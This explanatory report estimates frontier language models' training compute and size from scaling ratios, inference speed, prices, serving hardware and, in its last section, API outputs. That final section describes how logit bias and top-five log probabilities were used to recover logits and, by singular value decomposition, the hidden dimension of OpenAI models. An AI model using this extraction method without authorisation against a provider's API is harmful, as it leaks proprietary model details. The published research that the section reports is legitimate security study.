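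If the optimal number of active parameters halves at a fixed compute budget, the number of tokens doubles, so the ratio of tokens to active parameters quadruples.

For large sparse models, an analyst can use a ratio of about 120 training tokens per active parameter, which is the product of two rough numbers, 40 and 3. The first is roughly the ratio for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model whose size Meta chose with the help of its own scaling experiments. The second is a multiplier for a model that uses one in eight of its weights per token, estimated from the charts in the appendix of the Apple paper. For a model that uses one in 32, the same charts give a multiplier of about 6.

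With 120 tokens per active parameter instead of 20, training compute becomes 720N², where N is the number of active parameters. A budget of 10²⁵ FLOP then gives about 118 billion active parameters and 14 trillion tokens, instead of 290 billion and 5.8 trillion.

There is good evidence for the direction of this adjustment but little for its size. The dense starting point rests on one developer's data. The main worked example in Abnar and colleagues uses 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundred thousand times less than 10²⁵. They also count only arithmetic, leaving out memory and communication overhead, which may rise with sparsity.

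Real models don't follow the adjusted ratio closely either. Kimi K2 uses about one in 32 of its weights, so the method predicts 240 tokens per active parameter, half the actual figure. DeepSeek-V3 uses one in 18, so the method predicts between 120 and 240, but the actual figure is 400. Overtraining could explain both differences. If the leaked figures for GPT-4 are right, it was trained on about 46 tokens per active parameter, and assuming 120 would overestimate its training tokens by a factor of 2.6.

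Another option is to apply the old ratio to the total parameter count. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that accuracy on reasoning tasks peaks at around 20 tokens per total parameter, although tasks that depend on memorised facts favour fewer tokens and more parameters. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter and Kimi K2 on 15, both close to that ratio. But GLM-5 was trained on 38, and Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters in total, on about 370, so the close matches may be partly luck.

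### A lower ratio when text runs short

DeepMind trained all of its models on less than one full pass over the available text, so the ratio assumes that a developer who wants more tokens can find new ones. If the dataset is fixed at 5 trillion tokens, the ratio implies 250 billion parameters and doesn't show how to use any further compute.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, studied this situation with small models and datasets of 25 million to 400 million tokens. Their starting point was an earlier formula for training on repeated text:

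L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes, so UR is the D in the 6ND rule. The last term is a penalty for overfitting, where a model learns its training text too closely and predicts new text worse. The penalty grows with more passes and a larger model, and shrinks with more unique text. With a single pass, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to DeepMind's.

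Under earlier recipes, this penalty eventually made extra compute harmful. On 100 million tokens, the predicted loss started to rise somewhere between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. Baron and colleagues avoided this by increasing weight decay for larger models and for more passes. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, which limits overfitting. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. The loss then kept falling as they added compute, from 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP to under 3.20 at 10²⁰, whereas the loss under the older recipe never fell below 3.35.

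Larger models therefore become worthwhile even without new text. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026), from the research company Q Labs, extended the result to a dataset of 5 trillion tokens and a budget of 10²⁹ FLOP. Under the formula, the best model would have about 7,000 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla ratio gives, or more than 300 parameters for every unique token.

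This number is useful only as a sign of direction. The dataset in the extrapolation is 12,500 times larger than the largest one in the experiments, and the recommended parameter count is the total for every model in the averaged group, not the N of a single training run. The disclosed models in the table above were trained on at least 39 tokens per active parameter, which is also far from this regime.

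Repeating data also makes the ratio of tokens to parameters ambiguous. In one of the Q Labs tests, a model with 398 million parameters made 32 passes over 100 million tokens. It had 0.25 unique tokens per parameter but processed 8 per parameter. Compute estimates should use only the ratio of 8, since D counts repeated tokens.

### Borrowing a token count from open models

Overtraining and sparsity raise the ratio of training tokens to parameters, and scarce text may lower it, but outsiders rarely know how strongly each factor applies. Estimating the token count directly is usually better than inferring it from the ratio.

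Among the disclosed models in the table, the ratios range from 39 to 4,500 tokens per parameter, a factor of more than 100, while the token counts range only from 14.8 trillion to 40 trillion, a factor of 2.7. Developers tend to assemble one large dataset and use it for models of very different sizes. Meta trained both the 8-billion and the 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba used about 36 trillion for both Qwen3 models in the table. The number of tokens therefore depends more on who trained the model and when than on how many parameters it has.

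For a closed model from 2025 or 2026, a well-resourced developer would plausibly have at least as much text as Meta and Alibaba, which suggests 30 to 40 trillion tokens. Lowering the bottom of the range to 15 trillion allows for cases like Kimi K2. Token counts can differ even within a model family. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens, little more than half as many as Llama 4 Scout.

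For the same model with 100 billion active parameters, the Chinchilla ratio gives a training compute of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A token count taken from comparable models, 15 to 40 trillion, gives 9 × 10²⁴ to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 7.5 to 20 times as much. Using this token count also reduces the effect of an error in the parameter count N, because estimated compute then rises in proportion to N instead of N².

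The weakness of this method is that it relies on figures from developers who publish them. Closed developers may license more text, generate more with their own models, or repeat their data more often. Outsiders can't easily check this, so the top of the range needs a separate limit.

The supply of text provides an upper bound on training tokens. Baron and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that training datasets would match the stock of public human-written text in 2026. Villalobos and colleagues put that stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their figure already allows for discarding poor text and making several passes over the rest, so multiplying it by a number of passes would count the repeats twice.

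A tighter limit comes from the amount of text developers are known to have collected, which is 30 to 40 trillion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a dataset are almost as good as the same amount of new text, and that further passes help less and less. Four passes over 30 to 40 trillion tokens come to 120 to 160 trillion. A developer could go higher, especially with text written by other models, which doesn't count towards the stock of human text. But an estimate well above 160 trillion needs specific evidence.

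### The case of gpt-oss-120b

One such estimate is for gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model whose weights OpenAI made public in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 116.8 billion total and 5.13 billion active parameters but describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens". It also states that training took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With this figure, an analyst who assumes a speed for the chips can work out D, the number of training tokens.

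The calculation goes as follows:

1. 2.1 million hours is 7.56 × 10⁹ seconds of chip time.
2. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about 2 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, that means 4 × 10¹⁴ or 8 × 10¹⁴.
3. Multiplying speed by time gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 16-bit training or 6.0 × 10²⁴ for 8-bit.
4. Each token takes 6 × 5.13 billion = 3.08 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.
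5. Dividing gives 98 trillion tokens for 16-bit training or 196 trillion for 8-bit.

This would be 19,000 to 38,000 tokens per active parameter, at least four times the ratio for Qwen3-8B. The token count would also be several times that of any model in the table. OpenAI could have made many passes over its data, and it may have wanted the best model that fits on a single chip, whatever the training cost. But the assumptions behind this result still need checking.

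The number format alone changes the estimate by a factor of two. OpenAI writes that it converted most of the weights to a 4-bit format during post-training, but doesn't give the format for the main training run.

The assumed utilisation of 40% matters even more, and it is probably too high for this design. Each token uses only 4 of 128 experts in each layer, so the chips spend much of their time moving data between experts instead of doing arithmetic. Nvidia's *GPT OSS 120B*, a documentation page with test results for this architecture, includes a run on 64 H100s that processed 1,966 tokens per second per chip. Each chip therefore performed 58 trillion operations per second, about 6% of its 16-bit peak. At that speed, 2.1 million chip-hours would be enough to process only 15 trillion tokens.

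That run was a 100-step check that the software worked, and OpenAI would surely have done better in a real training run. Nvidia also lists a benchmark run on its newer GB200 chips, set up for speed, which reached 535 trillion operations per second, or about 21% of a GB200's 16-bit peak. An H100 at 21% of its own peak would process about 52 trillion tokens in the same number of hours. That may be an overestimate, because the benchmark used artificial data and forced an even load on the experts.

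| Assumed speed of each H100 | Operations per second | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of 8-bit peak | 800 trillion | 196 trillion |
| 40% of 16-bit peak | 400 trillion | 98 trillion |
| 21% of 16-bit peak, as in Nvidia's GB200 benchmark | 210 trillion | 52 trillion |
| Nvidia's H100 check | 58 trillion | 15 trillion |

The estimate also assumes that all 2.1 million hours went into pre-training. OpenAI gives the figure in the model card's section on pre-training and describes reinforcement learning (RL) in the next section, which suggests that the hours exclude RL. But OpenAI's wording is "the training run", and Nvidia announced that training the model took over 2.1 million hours, without limiting this to pre-training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the post-training as including "a high-compute RL stage". If that stage took a third of the hours, every token count in the table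 would fall by a third.

The smaller model in the release is another reason for doubt. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer hours than the larger model. It has 3.61 billion active parameters, so the same calculation at 40% utilisation gives 14 to 28 trillion tokens, which is an ordinary number. With the same tokens and utilisation, the larger model would have needed only 1.4 times as many hours as the smaller one. So either it trained on about seven times as many tokens, or its chips worked much less efficiently, or both. Lower efficiency is plausible, since a model with almost six times as many weights is harder to spread across chips.

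An estimate of 200 trillion tokens looks too high, because it requires 8-bit training and about twice the utilisation that Nvidia's benchmark reached. A range of 50 to 100 trillion fits the evidence better, though the total could still be in the range of other open models if the larger model was trained inefficiently. The Chinchilla ratio would have given gpt-oss-120b about 0.1 trillion tokens, which is too low by a factor of well over 100 on any of these assumptions.

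## Inferring model size from inference speed and price

If an analyst takes the token count from comparable open models, the main unknown left in the 6ND rule is N, the number of active parameters. Any customer can measure how fast a closed model produces text and look up what its developer charges. Speed and price both depend on the model's size, but also on the developer's chips, software and profit margin, so an estimate of N based on them can easily be several times too high or too low.

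### The bandwidth ceiling

A language model produces text one token at a time. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the chips can't start on one until they have finished the last. For every token, they have to move each weight they need from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The amount of data they can read per second, called memory bandwidth, therefore limits the speed:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

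One Nvidia H200 chip reads 4.8 terabytes per second, so a server with eight of them reads 38.4. If each token needs 200 billion weights and each weight takes one byte, the server has to read 200 gigabytes per token and can produce at most about 190 tokens per second. With 400 billion weights, the limit is about 95. Storing each weight in two bytes halves both limits.

Reading 200 gigabytes takes 5.2 milliseconds, but the arithmetic for one token is only two operations per weight, which eight H200s can do in about 0.025 milliseconds.

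The formula also works in reverse. At 100 tokens per second, this server can read at most 384 gigabytes per token, or 384 billion one-byte weights. But an outsider who sees only the speed doesn't know how many chips the developer uses. With sixteen chips, the limit would be 768 billion weights.

### Batches and sparse models

A server that handled one customer at a time would leave its arithmetic circuits idle for more than 99% of the time. Developers therefore process many customers' requests together in a batch, so that the chips read each weight once and use it for every request. For a dense model on a single chip, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token as the larger of two quantities:

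time per token = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Reading the weights takes pN/B seconds and the arithmetic takes 2bN/C seconds, where p is the number of bytes per weight, N the number of parameters, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, b the number of requests in the batch and C the chip's operations per second. Adding requests doesn't slow generation until the two times are equal, at b = pC/(2B). For an Nvidia H100 with 16-bit weights, that is about 300 requests. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates 240 for Google's TPU v5e chip.

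Batching makes a mixture of experts harder to size. Different customers' tokens go to different experts, so a batch needs many more weights than any single token does. If each token uses one in s experts, and the choices are random and independent, the expected share of the expert weights that the chips read is

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of 128 experts in each layer, so s is 32:

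| Requests in the batch | Share of expert weights read |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 32 | 64% |
| 100 | 96% |

At a batch size of 100, the chips read nearly all the weights, so speed depends more on the total parameter count than on the active parameter count.

GLM-5, which has 40 billion active parameters and about 750 billion in total, shows how much batch size can affect the estimate. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* puts its maximum speed at 3,047 tokens per second on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, assuming a single request, 4-bit weights and about 21 gigabytes read per token. In a large batch, the server would have to read about 375 gigabytes at each step, and the maximum would fall to about 170 tokens per second. An analyst who worked back from that speed, assuming the server read only the active parameters, would overestimate their number by a factor of almost 19.

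### Stored context and communication between chips

The chips also have to read stored context. For every earlier token in a conversation, the model keeps intermediate results in a "KV cache", which the chips read again for each new token. Every request has its own cache, so batching doesn't spread this cost. For small batches, How To Scale Your Model gives the minimum time to produce one token for every request as

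time = (requests × cache per request + size of the weights) ÷ memory bandwidth

In one example from How To Scale Your Model, sixteen TPU v5e chips run a model with 30 billion 8-bit weights on conversations of 8,192 tokens each. Generating one token for every request in a batch takes 2.5 milliseconds with 4 requests and 21 milliseconds with 256, partly because the chips' arithmetic speed becomes a limit. The same model on the same chips can therefore give each customer either 400 or 48 tokens per second. With the larger batch, the chips produce more than seven times as many tokens overall, so each token costs much less.

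The size of the cache depends on the model's design as well as on its parameter count. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes of cache per token, or 36 gigabytes for a request with a context of 100,000 tokens. By Erdil's calculation, the chips then read more cache than weights once a batch has more than seven requests. DeepSeek-V3 has over five times as many parameters but stores only about 60 kilobytes per token. Analysts therefore use speeds for short prompts where they can, because short prompts keep the cache small.

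A large model also has to run on many chips at once, and these have to combine their results several times in each layer. Each exchange takes a few microseconds, however little data it involves. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia, also treats this synchronisation as a basic limit on speed, along with memory bandwidth and capacity. Adding chips shortens the time spent reading from memory but lengthens the exchanges, so beyond some number of chips the model gets slower.

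Erdil calculates the shortest possible time per token for a large dense model as roughly

3 × (layers × exchanges per layer × delay)^(2/3) × (pN/B)^(1/3)

In DeepMind's dense models, the number of layers grew roughly as the fourth root of N. The first bracket then contributes a factor of N^(1/6) and the second a factor of N^(1/3), so the time per token grows as the square root of N.

This rule fits the dense models that Erdil checked. The shortest times per token for Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. The rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the larger two from the time for the smallest. For Meta's Llama 3 models, if the 8-billion-parameter model produces 400 tokens per second, the rule predicts 135 for the 70-billion model and 56 for the 405-billion model. These speeds were consistent with those of the fastest services on Nvidia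 chips in 2024.

Size estimates depend heavily on the choice of rule. If one model is half as fast as another, it is twice as large under the bandwidth formula but four times as large under the square-root rule.

### The trade-off between speed and cost

A developer can choose to serve a model quickly at a high cost per token or slowly at a low one. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* has measurements from June 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. When each user received 75 tokens per second, a B200 chip produced 255 tokens per second across all users. When each user received 100, the chip produced only 117, so the cost per token more than doubled.

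The size of the penalty depends on the hardware. On the B300, a later version of the chip, output fell only from 247 to 193 tokens per second.

Erdil's full model searches through batch sizes and numbers of chips to find the lowest cost at each speed. The table shows the settings it picks as the best balance for customers who value speed, with H100s at $2 an hour:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Bits per weight | Tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
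|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 39 billion | 16 | 128 | $0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 | 116 | $1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 8 | 61 | $1.31 |
| GPT-4 (leaked design) | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 16 | 61 | $4.53 |

Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 run at the same speed, although GPT-4 has more than four times as many total parameters and costs 3.5 times as much to serve. An analyst could tell them apart using speed and cost together, but not using speed alone.

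Cost can also be a poor guide to a model's active parameter count. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B differ by a factor of 11 in active parameters, but by only 19% in cost per output token.

### What input and output prices depend on

Developers charge separately for input tokens (the customer's prompt) and output tokens (the model's reply). The two prices are evidence about different parameter counts.

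The chips can process all the tokens of a prompt at the same time because they already have the whole text. They read the weights once for thousands of tokens, so speed is limited by arithmetic, which takes two operations per active parameter per token. The cost of input tokens therefore rises with the active parameter count and hardly depends on the total. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a million input tokens take 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. An H100 working at half its 8-bit peak does that in 200 seconds, which costs about $0.11 at $2 an hour.

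When generating output tokens, chips spend most of their time reading weights and caches, and each read of the weights serves every request in the batch. The cost per output token depends mainly on the total parameter count, the batch size and the length of the conversations. Erdil estimates that chips use about 17% of their arithmetic capacity when generating short replies with a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with at least 50% when processing prompts. Input tokens should then cost about a third as much as output tokens, which matched OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o at the time.

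For estimating training compute, the input price is the more useful of the two because it relates directly to N, but it gives only a loose upper limit. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. By the calculation above, $5 would cover the cost of processing a million input tokens with a model of 4.5 trillion active parameters if Anthropic made no profit and kept its chips fully busy.

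Prices for open models give a more realistic conversion. DeepInfra, a company that hosts open models in a competitive market, has charged $0.40 per million input tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which has 35 billion active parameters. The arithmetic alone would cost about $0.04, so even a competitive price can be ten times the theoretical minimum. Opus costs 12.5 times as much as Qwen3-Coder, so it would have about 440 billion active parameters if Anthropic and DeepInfra had the same markup, or about 150 billion if Anthropic's markup were three times as high.

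The output price often adds little information beyond the input price. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on both Opus and its smaller Sonnet models, so the ratio looks more like a pricing convention than a reflection of costs.

### The 2024 estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-known estimates from speed and price date from December 2024, when Epoch AI published an analysis by Ege Erdil, then one of its researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models he studied, but people still quote his results. He started from these speeds and prices for short prompts:

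| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100–150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Erdil then used an internal Epoch model of serving costs, an approach he set out in full in the 2025 paper. He assumed that an H200 cost $3 an hour and calculated the trade-off between speed and cost for GPT-4, taking its leaked design as correct. He repeated this for hypothetical smaller versions of GPT-4, looking for one that a developer could comfortably serve at over 100 tokens per second for well under $10 per million tokens. A version about an eighth of GPT-4's size fitted best, which implied that GPT-4o had about 200 billion total parameters. Erdil warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of 2.

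He guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion parameters. The model was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, and its speed didn't fall much even with 100,000 tokens of context.

Fairly strong evidence suggests that GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4. In Erdil's later paper, a model with GPT-4's leaked design reaches at most 106 tokens per second on H100s, regardless of cost. GPT-4o ran at about that speed or faster, for a sixth of the original GPT-4's price.

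The size of the difference is less certain. GPT-4o was 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, which by the square-root rule would make it 3 to 7 times smaller. If GPT-4 Turbo was as large as GPT-4, GPT-4o would have had roughly 240 to 550 billion parameters. The upper end is close to the 600 billion that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis later mentioned. The speed comparison is crude, because the rule is for dense models and OpenAI may have used different chips for the two models.

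The size estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends mostly on an assumed profit margin. Erdil acknowledged that a highly optimised service might break even serving the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price. His 2025 paper estimates that serving GPT-4 at 61 tokens per second would cost $4.53 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Anthropic charged for Sonnet. Sonnet could therefore have been as large as GPT-4 if Anthropic charged about three times its cost.

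Erdil's smaller versions of GPT-4 kept its proportions, so "an eighth of GPT-4" implies an eighth of its active parameters only if GPT-4o was equally sparse. The table shows what other designs would mean, assuming 15 trillion training tokens:

| Design of GPT-4o | Active parameters | Training compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| As sparse as DeepSeek-V3 | 11 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| As sparse as the leaked GPT-4 | 35 billion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
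| Dense | 200 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |

Erdil's factor of 2 applies to the total parameter count. The unknown sparsity changes training compute by a factor of 18.

He also gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. The developers didn't publish those sizes, so outsiders can't easily check the forecast.

### Comparing Claude Opus with open models on the same cloud

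In 2026, people in online discussions tried a simpler method on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Amazon and Google sell access to Opus through their clouds, along with open models of known size. If a cloud company uses similar chips and batch sizes for all these models, an analyst can estimate the size of Opus from the ratio of its speed to theirs, without knowing what the chips are or what they cost.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives the output speed of Opus 4.6, measured separately from the wait before the first token, as 44.7 tokens per second on Amazon's cloud, 42.8 on Google's, 42.0 on Microsoft's and 41.9 from Anthropic. In the online discussions, commenters said the clouds served Opus about half as fast as large Chinese models such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's Kimi, and usually concluded that Opus had about twice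 as many active parameters.

That conclusion depends on the rule that links speed to size, and on which parameter count the rule applies to. With DeepSeek-V3 (37 billion active, 671 billion total) and Kimi K2 (32 billion active, about 1 trillion total) as the references, the possible results are:

| Assumption about speed | Half the speed means | Result for Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Inversely proportional to active parameters | 2× the size | 64–74 billion active |
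| Follows the square root of active parameters | 4× the size | 130–150 billion active |
| Inversely proportional to total parameters | 2× the size | 1.3–2 trillion total |
| Follows the square root of total parameters | 4× the size | 2.7–4 trillion total |

Cloud providers run popular models in large batches, so the rows for total parameters are probably closer to the truth than the usual conclusion. The estimates for Opus in those rows are below Elon Musk's figure of 5 trillion parameters, but not by enough to rule it out. A 4-trillion-parameter model would have about 130 billion active parameters if it were as sparse as Kimi K2, and over 600 billion if it were as sparse as GPT-4 is according to leaked figures.

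A more basic objection is that the cloud companies may not serve all models the same way. In the same discussions, people noted that Amazon served the newest Opus and Sonnet models at about the same speed. The ratio method would imply that they are about the same size, yet Anthropic charges two thirds more for Opus. Amazon may assign more chips to Opus or run it in smaller batches.

The figures from Artificial Analysis also suggest that speed is partly a choice. The fastest of the four services is only 7% faster than the slowest, although Amazon and Google make their own AI chips and the four companies may well run Opus on different hardware. If chips determined the speed, the services would probably differ more. Anthropic may aim for the same speed everywhere, in which case the ratio contains little information about the model's size.

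### Limits from the memory of the serving hardware

A different argument starts from memory capacity instead of speed. The chips that serve a model have to hold all of its weights, including those of inactive experts, as well as the caches for every conversation in progress. Chips within one server or rack exchange data much faster than chips in separate ones, so a developer has good reason to build a model that fits into a single system. If half of the memory goes to caches and each weight takes up one byte, the limits are:

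| System | Memory | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia H100s | 0.64 terabytes | 0.3 trillion parameters |
| 8 Nvidia H200s | 1.1 terabytes | 0.6 trillion |
| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra (64 chips) | 6 terabytes | 3 trillion |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 (72 chips) | 14 terabytes | 7 trillion |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 (72 chips) | about 20 terabytes | 10 trillion |

Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's chips. If it designed Opus 4 for the Trainium 2 Ultra, the model would have at most about 3 trillion parameters. Both of Erdil's 2024 estimates fit within a server of eight H200s, and Patel's estimate of 600 billion parameters for GPT-4o just about fits too.

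A developer can exceed these limits by spreading a model over several systems, if it accepts slower or more expensive service, and storing weights in four bits instead of eight doubles the limits themselves. OpenAI apparently spread GPT-4 over several servers. At 16 bits per weight, the 1.8 trillion parameters reported in a leak take up 3.6 terabytes, more than five times the memory of a server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s, the chips OpenAI was using.

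Memory also gives only an upper limit, since a developer doesn't have to fill the system. Some analysts have still used it to estimate the size of Opus itself. They assume that Opus 4 fills half of a Trainium 2 Ultra, that Anthropic trained it on about 50,000 H100s, and that it chose the compute-optimal size at roughly 120 tokens per active parameter. This gives 3 trillion total parameters and 650 billion active ones. Each assumption is plausible, but developers often overtrain their models, in which case the active count would be lower.

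The estimates of active parameters for Opus thus range from 64 billion to 650 billion. The input price of $5 per million tokens can't narrow this range because it is well above the estimated cost at either end. By the H100 calculation above, a million input tokens would cost Anthropic about $0.07 at the lower figure and $0.72 at the upper one.

### Other reasons for a fast or cheap model

An analyst who infers a model's size from its price will overestimate the size if they assume too small a profit margin. Erdil found that companies hosting open Llama models charged less than twice what the chips cost to rent. Developers of closed models face less direct competition. Industry estimates of Anthropic's gross margin on API sales in 2026 range from over 70% to over 85%, which implies prices of roughly three to seven times cost. An analyst who assumed that prices were twice cost could overestimate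 both the cost of serving the model and its size by a factor of more than three.

Quantisation, which means storing weights in fewer bits, has the opposite effect. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil's model gives these results:

| Bits per weight | Tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83 | $0.70 |
| 8 | 99 | $0.37 |
| 4 | 122 | $0.23 |

Halving the number of bits increases speed by only about a fifth, because communication between chips takes as long as before, but it reduces cost by 40% to 50%. An analyst who assumes 16-bit weights for a model served in 8 bits would underestimate its size by a factor of almost 2 when inferring it from price, and by a factor of about 1.4 when inferring it from speed with the square-root rule.

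Speculative decoding also makes a model look smaller. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match its predictions. The large model reads its weights once for the whole group, so the bandwidth ceiling no longer applies to each token separately. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, states that this can double the speed at the same cost. In the paper, Llama 3.1 405B goes from 35 to 71 tokens per second. An analyst who applied the square-root rule without knowing about the drafting would estimate the model at about a quarter of its actual size.

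The gain varies with the text, because the small model guesses some kinds of text better than others. Erdil found that the large model accepted between 70% and 90% of the drafted tokens, depending on the prompt and the pair of models. When the small model drafts five tokens at a time, his formula gives an average of 2.8 tokens per pass at 70% acceptance and 4.1 at 90%. Two people who test the same service with different prompts could therefore measure quite different speeds.

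Service tiers can make a size estimate too high or too low. Developers may sell one model at several speeds and prices, and some offer a discount to customers who can wait hours for a reply. In the measurements for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a third more speed came with more than twice the cost. If an analyst compares one developer's fast tier with another's standard tier, the differences in speed and price will reflect the tiers more than the models.

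Newer chips make a model look smaller if the analyst assumes older ones. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil estimates that each generation of Nvidia chips up to the H100 increased speed by about 25% at the same cost. The next generation may have brought a much larger improvement for sparse models, whose experts can be spread over a rack of 72 closely linked chips. A second-hand summary on the forum of SemiWiki, a site about the chip industry, gives 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100's generation, depending on how fast the model is served. The upper figure is probably an extreme case, but even at the lower one, a developer could cut its price by a factor of almost ten without making the model smaller.

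Claude Opus shows how hard it is to infer a model's size from a price cut. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4 and 4.1, then released Opus 4.5 at one third of the price per token, as *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports. Some observers concluded that Opus 4.5 was much smaller, especially as it also ran faster. Others think it was about the same size and that Anthropic had finally received enough large-memory systems to serve it efficiently. The lower price and higher speed fit both explanations, and Anthropic may also have accepted a smaller margin to win customers.

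## Measuring architecture through a model's public interface

Speed and price depend on a developer's chips and business decisions as well as on the model, but a model's scores for possible next tokens come from the network itself and can reveal one of its dimensions exactly. In early 2024, two research groups used these scores to measure OpenAI models through the public API, the interface programmers use to send prompts and receive replies. Developers have since closed most of that access. Later studies rely on weaker signals, such as how long a model takes to start replying, and their results are much rougher.

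### Why output scores reveal the hidden dimension

Inside a language model, a list of numbers represents each token as it passes from layer to layer. The length of this list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. After the last layer, the model converts the list into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The step that produces the scores is a matrix multiplication:

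z = W × h

Here h is the final list of d numbers, where d is the hidden dimension, and z is the list of scores. W is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns.

The vocabulary is much larger than d. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens, so z has about 100,000 entries. But z is a weighted sum of the same d columns whatever the prompt, so it can vary in only d independent ways. For example, a toy model with three tokens and a hidden dimension of 1 might have the single column (1, 2, −1). It can output (2, 4, −2) or (3, 6, −3), but never (1, 0, 0). Someone who saw a few of its outputs would notice that they all lie on one line.

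If a model's hidden dimension d is 4,096, at most 4,096 of its output vectors can be linearly independent. An outsider can therefore find d by collecting outputs until the number of independent vectors stops growing.

Rounding errors complicate the count because they keep any output from being an exact combination of the others. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, which measures how much the outputs vary in each independent direction. Directions created by rounding errors have much smaller values than the real ones, so d is the number of values before the sharp drop.

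In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) estimated the hidden dimension of six open models this way. Their estimates were exact for three, including Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA (8,192), and off by one for two others. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because that model barely uses the other 11 directions.

### The 2024 measurements of OpenAI models

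OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, rather than the full list of scores. It also had a "logit bias" setting, which let customers add up to 100 to the scores of tokens they chose.

Together these two features let a researcher push four unlikely tokens into the top five, next to the token that was already the most likely, and read off all five log probabilities. Once the bias is subtracted, the differences between these log probabilities equal the differences between the original scores. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, calculate that recovering all the scores for one prompt takes 25,000 requests with a vocabulary of 100,000. Measuring only d takes fewer requests, since scores for slightly more than d tokens are enough.

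Carlini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind or universities, got OpenAI's permission to measure five models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (version 1106) | withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right. It asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but allowed the others because it had already retired those models.

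Finlayson and colleagues independently published a figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a later version, 0125, and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They nevertheless estimated the hidden dimension at 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make the result too high. About 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference.

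That adjustment is open to question. Babbage-002, which Carlini and colleagues also measured, has a hidden dimension of 1,536, which isn't a power of two. Developers usually choose multiples of 128, and the only one between 4,600 and 4,650 is 4,608, so the raw measurement may have been right. OpenAI and Carlini's team know the earlier version's hidden dimension, but the public can't check it.

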